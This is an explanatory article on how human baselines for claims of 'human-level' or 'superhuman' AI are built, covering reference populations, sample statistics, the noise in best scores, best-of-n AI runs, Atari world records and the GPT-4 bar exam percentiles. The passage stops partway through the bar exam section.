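# Best, median or expert percentile: which humans AI is measured against

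## What does "human level" mean when people differ?

Researchers call an AI system "human-level" at a task when it does about as well as people do, and "superhuman" when it does better. Such comparisons go back to the early days of the field, and they now appear in company announcements, forecasts and proposed laws. The difficulty is that people differ a great deal at almost any mental task. A child who learned chess last week and the world champion are both human, and a program can beat the child and lose to the champion. For this reason Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an essay on AI policy, rejects the idea of a single "human level". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, pointed to two questions that many definitions of AGI leave open: "what tasks?" and "which people?"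 (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.)

In practice, anyone who compares an AI with people makes four choices, stated or not:

- the reference population, meaning the people the claim is about, such as all adults, law graduates or working virologists
- the human sample, meaning the people who actually sat the test
- the statistic, meaning the rule that turns the sample's many scores into one figure
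- the way of combining tasks, if the claim covers more than one

Together these choices produce the human baseline, the single human figure compared with the AI's score. A comparison can also be unfair for other reasons, such as unequal time limits, tools or incentives. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that pay for people who worked on several language tests ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour.

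### The reference population and the human sample

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the whole world population as their reference group. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a narrower standard, the "well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues vary the population by task, counting only adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. When a skill is rare, the choice of population largely determines the result. Almost any working program will read chest X-rays better than the median adult, who cannot read them, but beating the median radiologist is much harder.

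Nobody can test a whole population, so researchers test a sample. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit (graduate students, collaborators, online crowdworkers) and then report a "human" average. Ten graduate students may represent graduate students fairly well, but they are weak evidence about adults in general.

Educational testers have rules for describing comparison groups, set out in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and two other American professional bodies have published it together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The course slides *Norms and Standardized Scores* quote two of the rules: comparison scores should refer to "clearly described populations", and a report should give the sampling procedure, the participation rate and the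 dates of testing. AI now has a similar reporting standard, at least for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers should report how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had and how they recruited them.

Romero and colleagues go further and try to correct for a mismatched sample. They take questions with known success rates, many from international school tests, and describe the test-takers and the world's population to a language model. The model then estimates the share *p* of all people who would answer each question correctly. The question's difficulty is −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), where the base *B* is fitted for each ability. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and one that only one in a thousand can answer has difficulty 3. An AI's position on the scale therefore corresponds to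 how rare its ability is among people, so the scale doesn't need the phrase "human level". To check the method, they predicted the results of a full group of test-takers from a subgroup, and the errors were low. However, that check covers only people who sat the tests, and extending the results to all of humanity still depends on the language model's estimate.

### The statistic

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of people. The median is the middle score, with half the group above it and half below. One very high or very low score shifts the mean but usually leaves the median where it was. A percentile gives a score's position in the group, so a score at the 90th percentile is higher than 90% of the group's scores, and the median is the 50th percentile. The sample maximum is the best score among the people tested, so it depends heavily on one person and on how many people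 took part.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) base their proposal on percentiles. They mention the sample maximum as a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

Language researchers have also used majority votes. SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks that was a standard test around 2020, had a human baseline for each task. Declerck and colleagues found that the baseline for one task was an average of individual scores, while most of the others scored the answer given by a majority of several people. When people make different mistakes, the others outvote each mistake, so the group scores higher than its typical member. Someone who reads "human: 93.6%" on one line and "human: 80.0%" on the next can't tell that the two figures measure different things. *STREAM (ChemBio)*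 recommends that developers briefly justify the human figure if it is neither the mean nor the same statistic they use for the model.

### Combining tasks

Most claims about human level cover several tasks. Researchers can add up the scores, require the AI to reach some level on most tasks, or require it to do so on every task. The last standard is far more demanding than it sounds, because an AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. By the time the AI matches people at its weakest skill, it will be far better than them at others. AI Impacts (2014) concluded that the first machine at least as good as a person at each skill would in practice look "very super-human".

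Burnell and colleagues state all four choices explicitly. Their reference population is adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the sample should be large and demographically representative of that group. People and AI systems do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, they would calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms, keeping the ten results separate. They would consider an AI that beats the median in nine faculties but falls below it in the tenth to have a significant weakness, one likely to cause trouble in at least some real situations.

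### Ten people, one AI and three tasks

Suppose that ten people and one AI take three tests, in translation, coding and statistics, each worth 100 points.

| | Translation | Coding | Statistics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 95 | 45 | 50 | 190 |
| Person B | 50 | 96 | 52 | 198 |
| Person C | 60 | 54 | 78 | 192 |
| Person D | 70 | 68 | 66 | 204 |
| Person E | 45 | 62 | 45 | 152 |
| Person F | 56 | 50 | 62 | 168 |
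| Person G | 70 | 80 | 58 | 208 |
| Person H | 40 | 35 | 45 | 120 |
| Person I | 74 | 58 | 70 | 202 |
| Person J | 60 | 62 | 54 | 176 |
| Mean of the ten | 62 | 61 | 58 | 181 |
| Median of the ten | 60 | 60 | 56 | 191 |
| Best of the ten | 95 | 96 | 78 | 208 |
| The AI | 76 | 72 | 80 | 228 |

The three summary rows treat each column separately, so 208 is the best total that any one person reached. Adding up the best result on each test gives a different figure: 95 + 96 + 78 = 269. That is a best-per-task baseline, which no single person need have achieved. Here is what a newspaper could truthfully print under each baseline:

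| Human baseline | People | AI | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 181 | 228 | "AI scores 26% above the average person" |
| Median on each task | 60, 60, 56 | 76, 72, 80 | "AI beats the typical person at all three tasks" |
| 80th percentile on each task | 8 of 10 people beaten | 9, 8 and 10 beaten | "AI outperforms at least 80% of people at every task" |
| Sample maximum on each task | 95, 96, 78 | 76, 72, 80 | "Best humans still lead AI in translation and coding" |
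| Best total by one person | 208 | 228 | "AI outscores every person tested" |
| Best-per-task total | 269 | 228 | "AI well short of top human performance" |

All six headlines rest on the same 33 scores. The last two can both be true because they measure the AI against different baselines. Person G has the highest total but is not the best at any single job. The 269 comes from the specialists A, B and C, who rank only sixth, fourth and fifth overall. An employer who must hire one person for all three jobs should compare the AI with G, while one who can give each job to a specialist should compare it with the 269. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, takes the second approach and sets its expert baseline task by task.

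Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports a similar split in a real mathematics competition. OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini solved about 22% of the problems, more than the average human team (19%) but fewer than the best team (about 26%). The eight teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

Adding up scores also involves an implicit choice of weights. The totals in the invented example give the three tests equal weight. If coding counts three times because the job is mostly coding, person B overtakes the AI, 390 points to 372.

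The median also gives odd results when several tasks are combined. Someone with exactly the median score on each test would total 176, well under the median total of 191. Person J comes within two points of the median on all three tests and finishes seventh of ten. With more tasks, even people like J disappear. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, compared ten body measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He counted a man as roughly average on a measurement if he fell within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread), a band that includes between a quarter and a third of the men on most measurements. In height, 1,055 men qualified, and 302 of them were also average in chest circumference. After five measurements 28 men remained, after nine there were two, and after the tenth there were none. Mental skills may go together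 more or less closely than body measurements do, but each further requirement still removes people, so there may be nobody who is as good as the median person at everything, just as there may be nobody who is as good as the best person at everything.

Finally, the meaning of the scores depends on who the ten people are. If they were drawn at random from all adults, the AI's lead is over ordinary people, and ten is a small sample of them. If they are professional translators who picked up some coding, the AI's 76 in translation is impressive and its 72 in coding much less so.

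### Better than most, better than all those tested, better than anyone

"Superhuman" can mean that an AI is better than most people, better than every person tested, or better than anyone alive. In chess the difference no longer matters, because the best programs are stronger than any human. The essay *superhuman isn't well specified* puts the average serious player at about 1500 on the Elo chess rating scale, the best human at 2837 and the best programs at about 3700.

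Radiology is the essay's harder case. In 2017 the developers of CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays, compared it with four radiologists, and it beat three of them. Since fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, CheXNet was better than 99% of humanity. The fourth radiologist, who beat it, might have been an exceptional reader or might have had a good day, and a group of four is too small to tell which.

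An AI result from October 2026 fits the middle sense of the word. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, a study by the AI-testing company Mercor, Barton (2026) gave four accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants, who scored from 0% to about 90%, with an average of about 37%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, better than even the best junior. Barton's wording makes clear that this result is about juniors. A senior accountant might also score 100%, and since no higher score is possible, these tasks could not show whether the AI or the senior was better. *relative ability*, a glossary entry on levels of machine skill, gives tic-tac-toe as an example of the same ceiling in games. People learn to play it perfectly after a little practice, so perfect play by a machine is not superhuman.

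Morris and colleagues call a system "superhuman" only if it outperforms 100% of humans. Systems at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults are "competent", "expert" and "exceptional". Outperforming everyone in a sample can establish the superhuman claim only if the sample includes the best person in the world. Chess has ratings and a champion, so IBM could test its computer Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov. For the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it could invite the star contestants Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Declerck and colleagues contrast those matches with the vague human baselines common in language research. Most occupations have no agreed champion. Even beating the champion may not meet the stricter rule in *relative ability*, which requires a superhuman system to always win and dates that stage in computer chess to 2006, nine years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

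Some definitions of advanced AI require more than any individual can do. *Keep the Future Human* defines "full" AGI as top-expert performance at essentially every cognitive task, which it says no human has. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use "AGI" for roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. Their "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable, and without a cut-off the experts could first build a superintelligence and then use it to solve the problem.

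## How noisy is the best score in a sample of people?

If CheXNet's four radiologists were a random sample of radiologists, statisticians can use order statistics to work out how good the best of them is likely to have been. An order statistic is the score at a given rank in a sample, such as the best, the second best or the middle one. The best score is an unreliable human baseline because it varies a lot from one group of people to the next and tends to rise when more people take the test, even if people in general have not improved.

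### Where the best person stands in the population

Suppose a researcher draws *n* people at random from a reference population and tests them. Assume for now that the test measures skill perfectly and that no two people tie. The researcher wants to find the percentile of the sample's top scorer in the whole population.

Start with one person. By the definition of a percentile, a tenth of the population stands between the 40th and 50th percentiles, another tenth between the 50th and 60th, and so on. Someone drawn at random is therefore equally likely to stand at any percentile, and the chance of standing below a level *u* (written as a fraction, so 0.9 for the 90th percentile) is simply *u*. The best of *n* people stands below *u* only if all *n* of them do. Since the draws are independent, the chances multiply:

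P(best of *n* is below *u*) = *u* × *u* × … × *u* = *u*<sup>*n*</sup>

This is the Beta(*n*, 1) distribution, and its mean is *n*/(*n* + 1). We can also find the mean without calculus. If we draw one more person from the same population, each of the *n* + 1 people is equally likely to be the best, so the new person beats the previous best with probability 1/(*n* + 1). On average, then, 1/(*n* + 1) of the population is better than the best person tested.

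The best of ten random people is on average at 10/11, or about the 91st percentile. The range that contains the best person 95% of the time leaves 2.5% at each end, so its limits are the solutions of *u*<sup>10</sup> = 0.025 and *u*<sup>10</sup> = 0.975. These are 0.69 and 0.997, so the best of ten could plausibly be anyone from the 69th percentile to someone whom only three people in a thousand can beat.

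| People tested | Mean percentile of the best | Central 95% range | Chance that the best is below the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 2.5th to 97.5th | 90% |
| 3 | 75th | 29th to 99th | 73% |
| 4 | 80th | 40th to 99th | 66% |
| 10 | 91st | 69th to 99.7th | 35% |
| 12 | 92nd | 74th to 99.8th | 28% |
| 30 | 97th | 88th to 99.9th | 4% |
| 100 | 99th | 96th to 99.97th | 0.003% |

The best of four radiologists could thus be slightly worse than the median radiologist. The best of Mercor's 12 junior accountants is a better yardstick, but even if the 12 were a random draw, there is more than a one-in-four chance that at least a tenth of all junior accountants would do better.

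None of this depends on how skill is spread through the population, because the share of the population between any two chosen ranks of a random sample always follows a Beta distribution. This general result goes back to work by the statisticians Wilks, Scheffé and Tukey in the 1940s, and *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian, 2026) sets it out.

The same formula gives the chance that an AI beats everyone tested. An AI at the 80th percentile beats all three people in a random sample about half the time, since 0.8<sup>3</sup> is 0.51. With ten people, it beats them all only 11% of the time. A fairly modest system can therefore outperform every participant in a small study, and a much better system can fail to do so because one exceptional person took part.

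Engineers have met this problem in safety analysis, where they run a computer model of a device such as a nuclear reactor many times with slightly different inputs and compare the highest output with the safety limit. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, objected that the procedure is not repeatable, because if a second team does the same number of runs, its highest output will exceed the first team's half the time. They also worked out that if nine more teams repeat the exercise, the number of them that exceed the first team's maximum is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9. Similarly, if a laboratory publishes the best score from a sample of people, there is a 10% chance that none of nine similar laboratories will find anyone better, and a 10% chance that all nine will.

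### How high the best score is

A percentile doesn't show how many points the best person scored. Estimating that requires an assumption about how scores are spread, usually that they follow a bell curve. This curve, the normal distribution, fits many test scores reasonably well near the middle.

Measure skill in standard deviations (SD) from the population mean. For the best of *n* people to score *x*, one of them must score *x* and the other *n* − 1 must score less, and any of the *n* could be the one on top. Averaging over all values of *x* gives the expected maximum:

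E(best of *n*) = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of people below *x*. For more than five people, the integral generally needs a computer. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected gap between the best and worst of 100 people as 5.015 SD. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the best is expected to be half that, 2.51 SD, above the mean. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists this expected value for every sample size up to 200, including 1.54 SD for ten people.

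For larger samples, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give a short formula for the expected maximum in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The formula, (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>, works for samples of up to a hundred million people. They also give a formula for the maximum's standard deviation, or sampling error, which is how much it typically varies from one sample to the next.

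| People tested | Expected best score | Sampling error of the best | Expected median | Sampling error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 SD | 0.59 SD | 0 | 0.37 SD |
| 100 | 2.51 SD | 0.43 SD | 0 | 0.125 SD |
| 1,000 | 3.24 SD | 0.35 SD | 0 | 0.04 SD |

On an IQ-style scale, with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, the best of ten people would score about 123 on average, the best of 100 about 138 and the best of 1,000 about 149. The expected median is 100 in all three cases. If two laboratories gave the same test to 10 and 1,000 people from the same population, their "best human" scores would differ by about 26 points on average. An AI that scored 135 would typically count as superhuman against the smaller sample but fall well short of the best human in the larger one.

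The sampling errors also differ. For a percentile *p* in a large sample of *n* people, the error is approximately √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) divided by the height of the bell curve at that percentile. With 100 people, this gives 0.05/0.399 = 0.125 SD for the median and 0.03/0.1755 = 0.17 SD for the 90th percentile. The maximum's error is 0.43 SD, two and a half times that of the 90th percentile and more than three times that of the median. The 90th percentile is therefore a demanding baseline with only a little more noise than the median.

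Testing more people does little to reduce the error in the maximum. Going from 100 people to 1,000 cuts the median's error by two thirds, but it cuts the maximum's error only from 0.43 to 0.35 SD. It also raises the expected maximum by 0.73 SD, which is more than the 0.43 SD error with 100 people.

The median of a sample estimates the population's median and gets closer to it as the sample grows. The best score in a small sample is a poor estimate of the best in the population. In a profession of 10,000 people with normally distributed skill, the best member would be about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of ten members drawn at random would average only 1.54. The chance that those ten include the profession's best member is one in a thousand.

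### Heavy tails and hard ceilings

The bell curve has thin tails, so very few people score far from the mean. Some measures of performance have heavier tails. If the score is the number of problems solved in a month, or the money a trader makes, a few people may score many times the median.

Pál and Makai simulated a case of this kind with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score follows a bell curve, so the scores have a long upper tail. The median score was about 12. They drew 1,000 samples of 59 values each and recorded the highest value in each, which ranged from 22 to 132. The first sample's maximum was about 45, and 234 of the next thousand exceeded it.

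The medians of such samples would vary far less than the maxima. With these settings, 95% of medians would fall between about 10 and 14, while 95% of maxima would fall between about 26 and 65, a range nearly ten times as wide. If the scores were normally distributed and the sample size were the same, the range for the maximum would be just under three times as wide as the range for the median.

An even heavier tail makes the maximum *less* stable in larger samples. If the share of people who score above *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*<sup>3</sup>, testing ten times as many people roughly doubles both the expected maximum and its sampling error.

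The size of the best person's lead depends partly on the scale, though. Taking the logarithm of every score in the lognormal example turns the distribution into an ordinary bell curve. The same person is still on top, at the same percentile, but their lead over the others looks much smaller.

A hard ceiling on scores can make the best score less noisy than the median. Imagine a test on which people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In a sample of 100 people, the best score is typically within a point or two of 100, and its sampling error is about 1 point, compared with about 5 points for the median. If a test is easy enough for 5% of the population to get full marks, a sample of 100 people will include at least one perfect score more than 99% of the time, so the best score will be 100% in almost every study of that size. This stability comes from the test and does not show that the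 studies found the best people.

The *percentile* of a sample's best score follows a simple formula, but the uncertainty in points depends on the shape of the upper tail, and a small sample contains almost no information about that. This is why Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind could call the uncertainty around a maximum hard to quantify. The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error by drawing new samples from the data already collected, doesn't solve the problem, because no resample can contain a score higher than the best one observed. With ten people, about 65% of resamples will have exactly that score as their maximum.

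### How many people to test

The formula *u*<sup>*n*</sup> can also be used to find how many people a study needs to include someone above a given percentile. The chance that at least one of *n* random people scores above percentile *p*, written as a fraction, is 1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For this chance to be at least 95%, *n* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(*p*). That is 29 people for the 90th percentile and 299 for the 99th.

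Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, call this Wilks' formula and report that Germany's nuclear safety institute introduced it to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. There it tells engineers how many simulations to run. It applies to people without any change, and it extends to the second-best score, which is less exposed to one freak performance but requires a larger sample:

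| To be 95% confident that the person stands above | Best person: number to test | Second best: number to test |
|---|---|---|
| the median | 5 | 8 |
| the 90th percentile | 29 | 46 |
| the 95th percentile | 59 | 93 |
| the 99th percentile | 299 | 473 |

The formula can also show how high a percentile an existing sample supports. Blatman and colleagues had 21 measurements of radioactive caesium on waste objects. The highest was 156.67 becquerels per square centimetre and the second highest was 79.67. With 95% confidence, the highest exceeded at least 86.7% of all the objects, and the second highest at least 79.3%. The highest reading was about twice the second, but its guaranteed percentile was only about 7 points higher. If 21 randomly chosen programmers took a test and one scored twice as much as the runner-up, an evaluator could guarantee only the same two percentiles, unless they assumed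 a shape for the distribution of scores.

Wilks' formula assumes random sampling, which hardly any human baseline for AI uses. McVittie and colleagues studied what happens when this assumption fails. Their example is a Canadian study of ageing that screened older people for dementia at one point in time. People who live with dementia for many years are more likely to be alive at that point, so the sample contains too many long survivors. In simulations of this kind of bias, the standard rule gave too small a sample size in almost all cases. The corrected formulas require some knowledge of both the population and the bias, so no single rule fits every case.

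Samples for tests of skill probably include too few of the best people, because they are busy or expensive. Suppose that members of the top tenth are half as likely as others to accept an invitation. Each participant then has about a 5.3% chance of coming from that group, instead of 10%, and the required sample rises from 29 to 56. If nobody in the top tenth ever accepts, no sample is large enough. A recruiter who screens for strong candidates produces the opposite error, and the best of a small group may rank higher than expected from the table.

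Pál and Makai recommend instead using the same data to count how many results fall below the limit. In a comparison with people, this means counting how many of them the AI beats, which uses everyone's result rather than relying on one person's. If an AI beats 90 of 100 randomly chosen people, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population it beats runs from about 83% to 94%. That share is the AI's percentile, and another laboratory that repeats the study can be expected to get a similar estimate.

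### The luck in a top score

Real tests, unlike the one assumed so far, don't measure skill perfectly. A person may guess well, sleep badly or get questions on a favourite topic, and anyone who comes first out of 100 has probably had some good luck. Their true skill, meaning their average score over many equivalent tests, is on average lower than their score on this one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. According to *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing*, the effect is stronger for scores further from the mean and for less reliable tests.

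Reliability has an exact meaning here. The Personality Project, a website on personality research, defines it as the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. It is 1 if luck plays no part and 0 if the scores are all luck. The best linear estimate of a person's true score, known as Kelley's formula, is:

estimated true score = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

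Suppose 100 people take a test with a mean of 60, an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.8. If the observed scores follow a bell curve, the top score will be about 60 + 2.51 × 10 = 85. The formula gives that person an estimated true score of 60 + 0.8 × 25 = 80. About 5 of the 85 points are therefore luck, and the same person would be expected to score about 80 on a new version of the test.

The top scorer may not be the most skilled person tested. With a reliability of 0.8, true scores have an SD of √0.8 × 10 = 8.9, so the highest true score among the 100 will be about 60 + 2.51 × 8.9 = 82. The published record of 85 is higher than anyone's true score. If all 100 people sit the fresh version, the top score will again be about 85, but quite possibly from a different person. An AI that reliably scores 83 would lose to the "best human" in both studies, although it scores higher than any participant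 typically does.

The estimate from Kelley's formula also depends on which group supplies the mean. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* points out that two people with the same score on the same test can get different estimates if the analyst uses different comparison groups (norm samples) for them. If the person who scored 85 came from a group of specialists with a mean of 80, and the reliability were the same, the estimate would be 84. Less of a specialist's high score is likely to be luck, because high scores are more common among specialists.

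Luck barely inflates the median, because people near the middle are about as likely to have had bad luck as good, and the errors largely cancel. An evaluator who still wants to use the maximum can remove most of the bias by retesting the top scorers and using only their second scores.

### The best of several AI runs

AI scores vary too. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can get different scores on the same test. Developers also try different prompts, tools and settings. If they report only the best result, that score has the same upward bias as a top human score.

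If a model averages 70 points and its score varies from run to run with an SD of 3, the best of 5 runs will average 70 + 1.16 × 3 = 73.5, and the best of 20 will average 75.6. A developer with a larger testing budget can therefore gain about two points over a competitor with an identical system.

*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) is about how to estimate this effect from a limited number of machine-learning runs. The idea is to take every smaller set of a given size that could be drawn from those runs and average the best scores. For example, three runs that scored 60, 70 and 80 form three possible pairs, whose best scores are 70, 80 and 80, so the expected best of two runs is about 76.7. If developers publish this figure for one run, two runs and so on, readers can compare systems at an equal number of runs.

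The same bias also arises when picking the best of several models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined public leaderboards, where the top entry counts as the state of the art. A leaderboard's tasks are a sample of all the tasks it could have contained, and the top model probably benefited by luck from which ones were chosen. To estimate this luck, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, ranked all the models again and measured how much higher each new winner scored on the smaller set than on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess down, because scores on a full benchmark are less noisy than scores on part of it.

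On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of the 173 entries were tied for first place at 79.2% in a snapshot from February 2026. Xu and colleagues estimate that this top score was inflated by 0.9 percentage points, which lowers the leaders to 78.3%. That correction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. Their method could not separate the two leaders from eleven other entries.

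Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest values came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks each. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues also checked their correction by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. On average, the winner's score had been 2.38 points too high, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73. Their estimates leave out random variation between runs, because they used each model's published answers. Developers who pick their best run add further bias.

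Comparing the best of 20 AI runs with the average person favours the AI, while comparing one AI run with the best of 100 people favours the people. Using the best score on both sides is fair only if there are as many runs as people. If an AI's scores vary from run to run exactly as human scores vary from person to person, the best of 20 runs will beat the best of ten people two times out of three, because each of the 30 scores is equally likely to be the highest and 20 of them belong to the AI. Noise of this size also makes it uncertain when an AI passed the human baseline.

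The best of several attempts sometimes reflects a real ability. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so a system that writes 20 proofs, one of them correct, can find the correct one and give it to the user. With a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion, nobody may know which of the 20 answers is right until much later. If the evaluator uses an answer key to pick the best one, the score describes a service that no patient or client could get.

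## How far does the comparison group move a result?

Chance differences in who takes a test can shift a human baseline by perhaps half a standard deviation. Choosing a different kind of person can shift it much further, even when the AI's performance stays the same. Two well-known results, one from Atari video games and one from the American bar exam, show by how much. A 2026 proposal would replace such hand-picked groups with the whole world population.

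### A games tester and the record holders

In 2015 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented DQN, a program that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 console from the screen and the score alone. Points in one game can't be compared with points in another, so researchers convert them into human-normalised scores. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

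Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the human reference is 100%. In the game Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, so an agent that averages 60 points scores 100 × (60 − 1.7)/(30.5 − 1.7), or about 202%.

The human in DQN's formula was a professional games tester. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the usual baseline represents a person with two hours of play. The tester was a sample of one and was not chosen at random, but the tester's scores became a fixed standard, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses "professional-human" reference scores. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's system Gato, instead refers to beating the "average human" and, in the same passage, to "super-human performance".

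Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the tester's scores a "beginner" baseline. They took the world records for 58 games from the Twin Galaxies website and applied the same formula to them. The median record was about 4,400% of the baseline. The mean was 99,300%, because the records in a few games are extremely high. Rainbow, the leading agent at the time, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

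On the usual scale, Rainbow typically scored twice as high as "the human". When Toromanoff and colleagues rescaled its published scores so that the world record counted as 100%, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

Some of this gap could come from the test conditions, because evaluators stopped Rainbow's games after 30 minutes, while record holders had played for hours. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score grows with time. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, which among other things made it harder to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, and tested it with and without the time limit. Removing the limit increased the number of records Rainbow beat from one to three, but raised its median only from 2.6% to 2.8%, so the limit explains little of the typical gap.

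### Later agents

DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) was the first agent to beat the ordinary human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) recounts that the agent's developers called this superhuman performance. In the submarine game Seaquest, it averaged 999,998 points, against about 42,000 for the human baseline. Three other agents in the same comparison averaged exactly 999,999 with no variation, which suggests they had reached the highest score the game can show. A successor, described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), also beat the baseline in all 57 games, with far less training.

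World records were harder to beat than the ordinary human reference. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) presented an agent called LBC, whose mean score on the ordinary scale was 10,078%, about a hundred times that reference. LBC beat the world record in only 24 of the 57 games. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* puts its mean at 76.67% on the record scale and reports that no agent had reached an average of 80% by 2025.

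Even the ordinary human baseline is still hard to reach when training is more limited. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested agents on ten games chosen because progress on them had been slow. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns from a single copy of the game, and its median score was 69% of the human reference. In five of the ten games, the human did at least as well as every agent they compared. None of them finished with a positive score in Pitfall!, although Agent57 and its successor had both beaten the human in that game. Wayfarer trained on 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of continuous play, while Agent57 used tens of billions.

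General-purpose models are weaker still at these games. *AtariBench* (2026) compared vision-language models, which take in images and text, with agents trained for one game. In 30-second trials, the specialised agents came first in 14 of 16 games.

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly language-model agents reach a goal in nine video games and compares their times with human world records. Three models reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue by playing from screenshots. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 needed about 160,000 frames, or roughly 45 minutes of game time, and Grok 4.6 needed about 477,000. The human record is about 40,000 frames, or 11 minutes. Scoring only whether each model finished would have given all three the same result. No agent matched a world record in any of the nine games, and the best average time was more than twice the record.

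### Should "superhuman" mean beating the record?

Fan and colleagues argue that the usual baseline greatly underestimates what people can do, and that an agent is superhuman only in games where it beats the world record. The second claim is hard to dispute if "superhuman" strictly means better than any human. An agent doesn't meet that standard if even one person has scored higher, however unrepresentative that person is.

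Records are nevertheless hard to compare with agents' scores. Record holders are self-selected, usually pick a game that suits them, and can try as often as they like before submitting their best result. Researchers usually report an agent's average, and Toromanoff and colleagues recommend averaging 100 consecutive games. An agent could therefore play better than the record holder usually does and still fall short of the record. A fair comparison would also require the record holder's average.

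Records also tend to rise with the number of people and attempts, so a record in a famous game is probably much harder to beat than one in a game that hardly anyone plays competitively. A count such as 24 out of 57 gives both records equal weight.

The objection about unlimited attempts also applies to the agents. At 60 frames a second, the billion frames LBC used per game amount to about 193 days of non-stop play, and ten billion frames would take more than five years. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* would call an agent superhuman only if it surpassed people in both learning efficiency and final performance. Some researchers instead give agents and people similar amounts of practice. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) uses the Atari 100k benchmark, which limits agents to just under two hours of play per game. This is a fair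 test of whether a machine learns as quickly as a beginner, but it can't show whether the machine plays better than an expert.

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) defines an agent as "human-level" if it matches the average-human score and "superhuman" if it exceeds the best-human score. This convention is sensible and would have ruled out most of the superhuman claims made for Atari agents. It still requires an average over many people, which one tester's scores cannot provide.

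### Four percentiles for one bar exam result

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for lawyers that many American states share, combines multiple-choice questions with written work. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a score of 297, well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

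Two law schools described GPT-4's bar exam result differently. Illinois Institute of Technology's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reported 75% correct answers, against a human average of 68%, and placed GPT-4 in the 90th percentile. Bucerius Law School in Germany also reported 75% but placed GPT-4 in the "top 15%".

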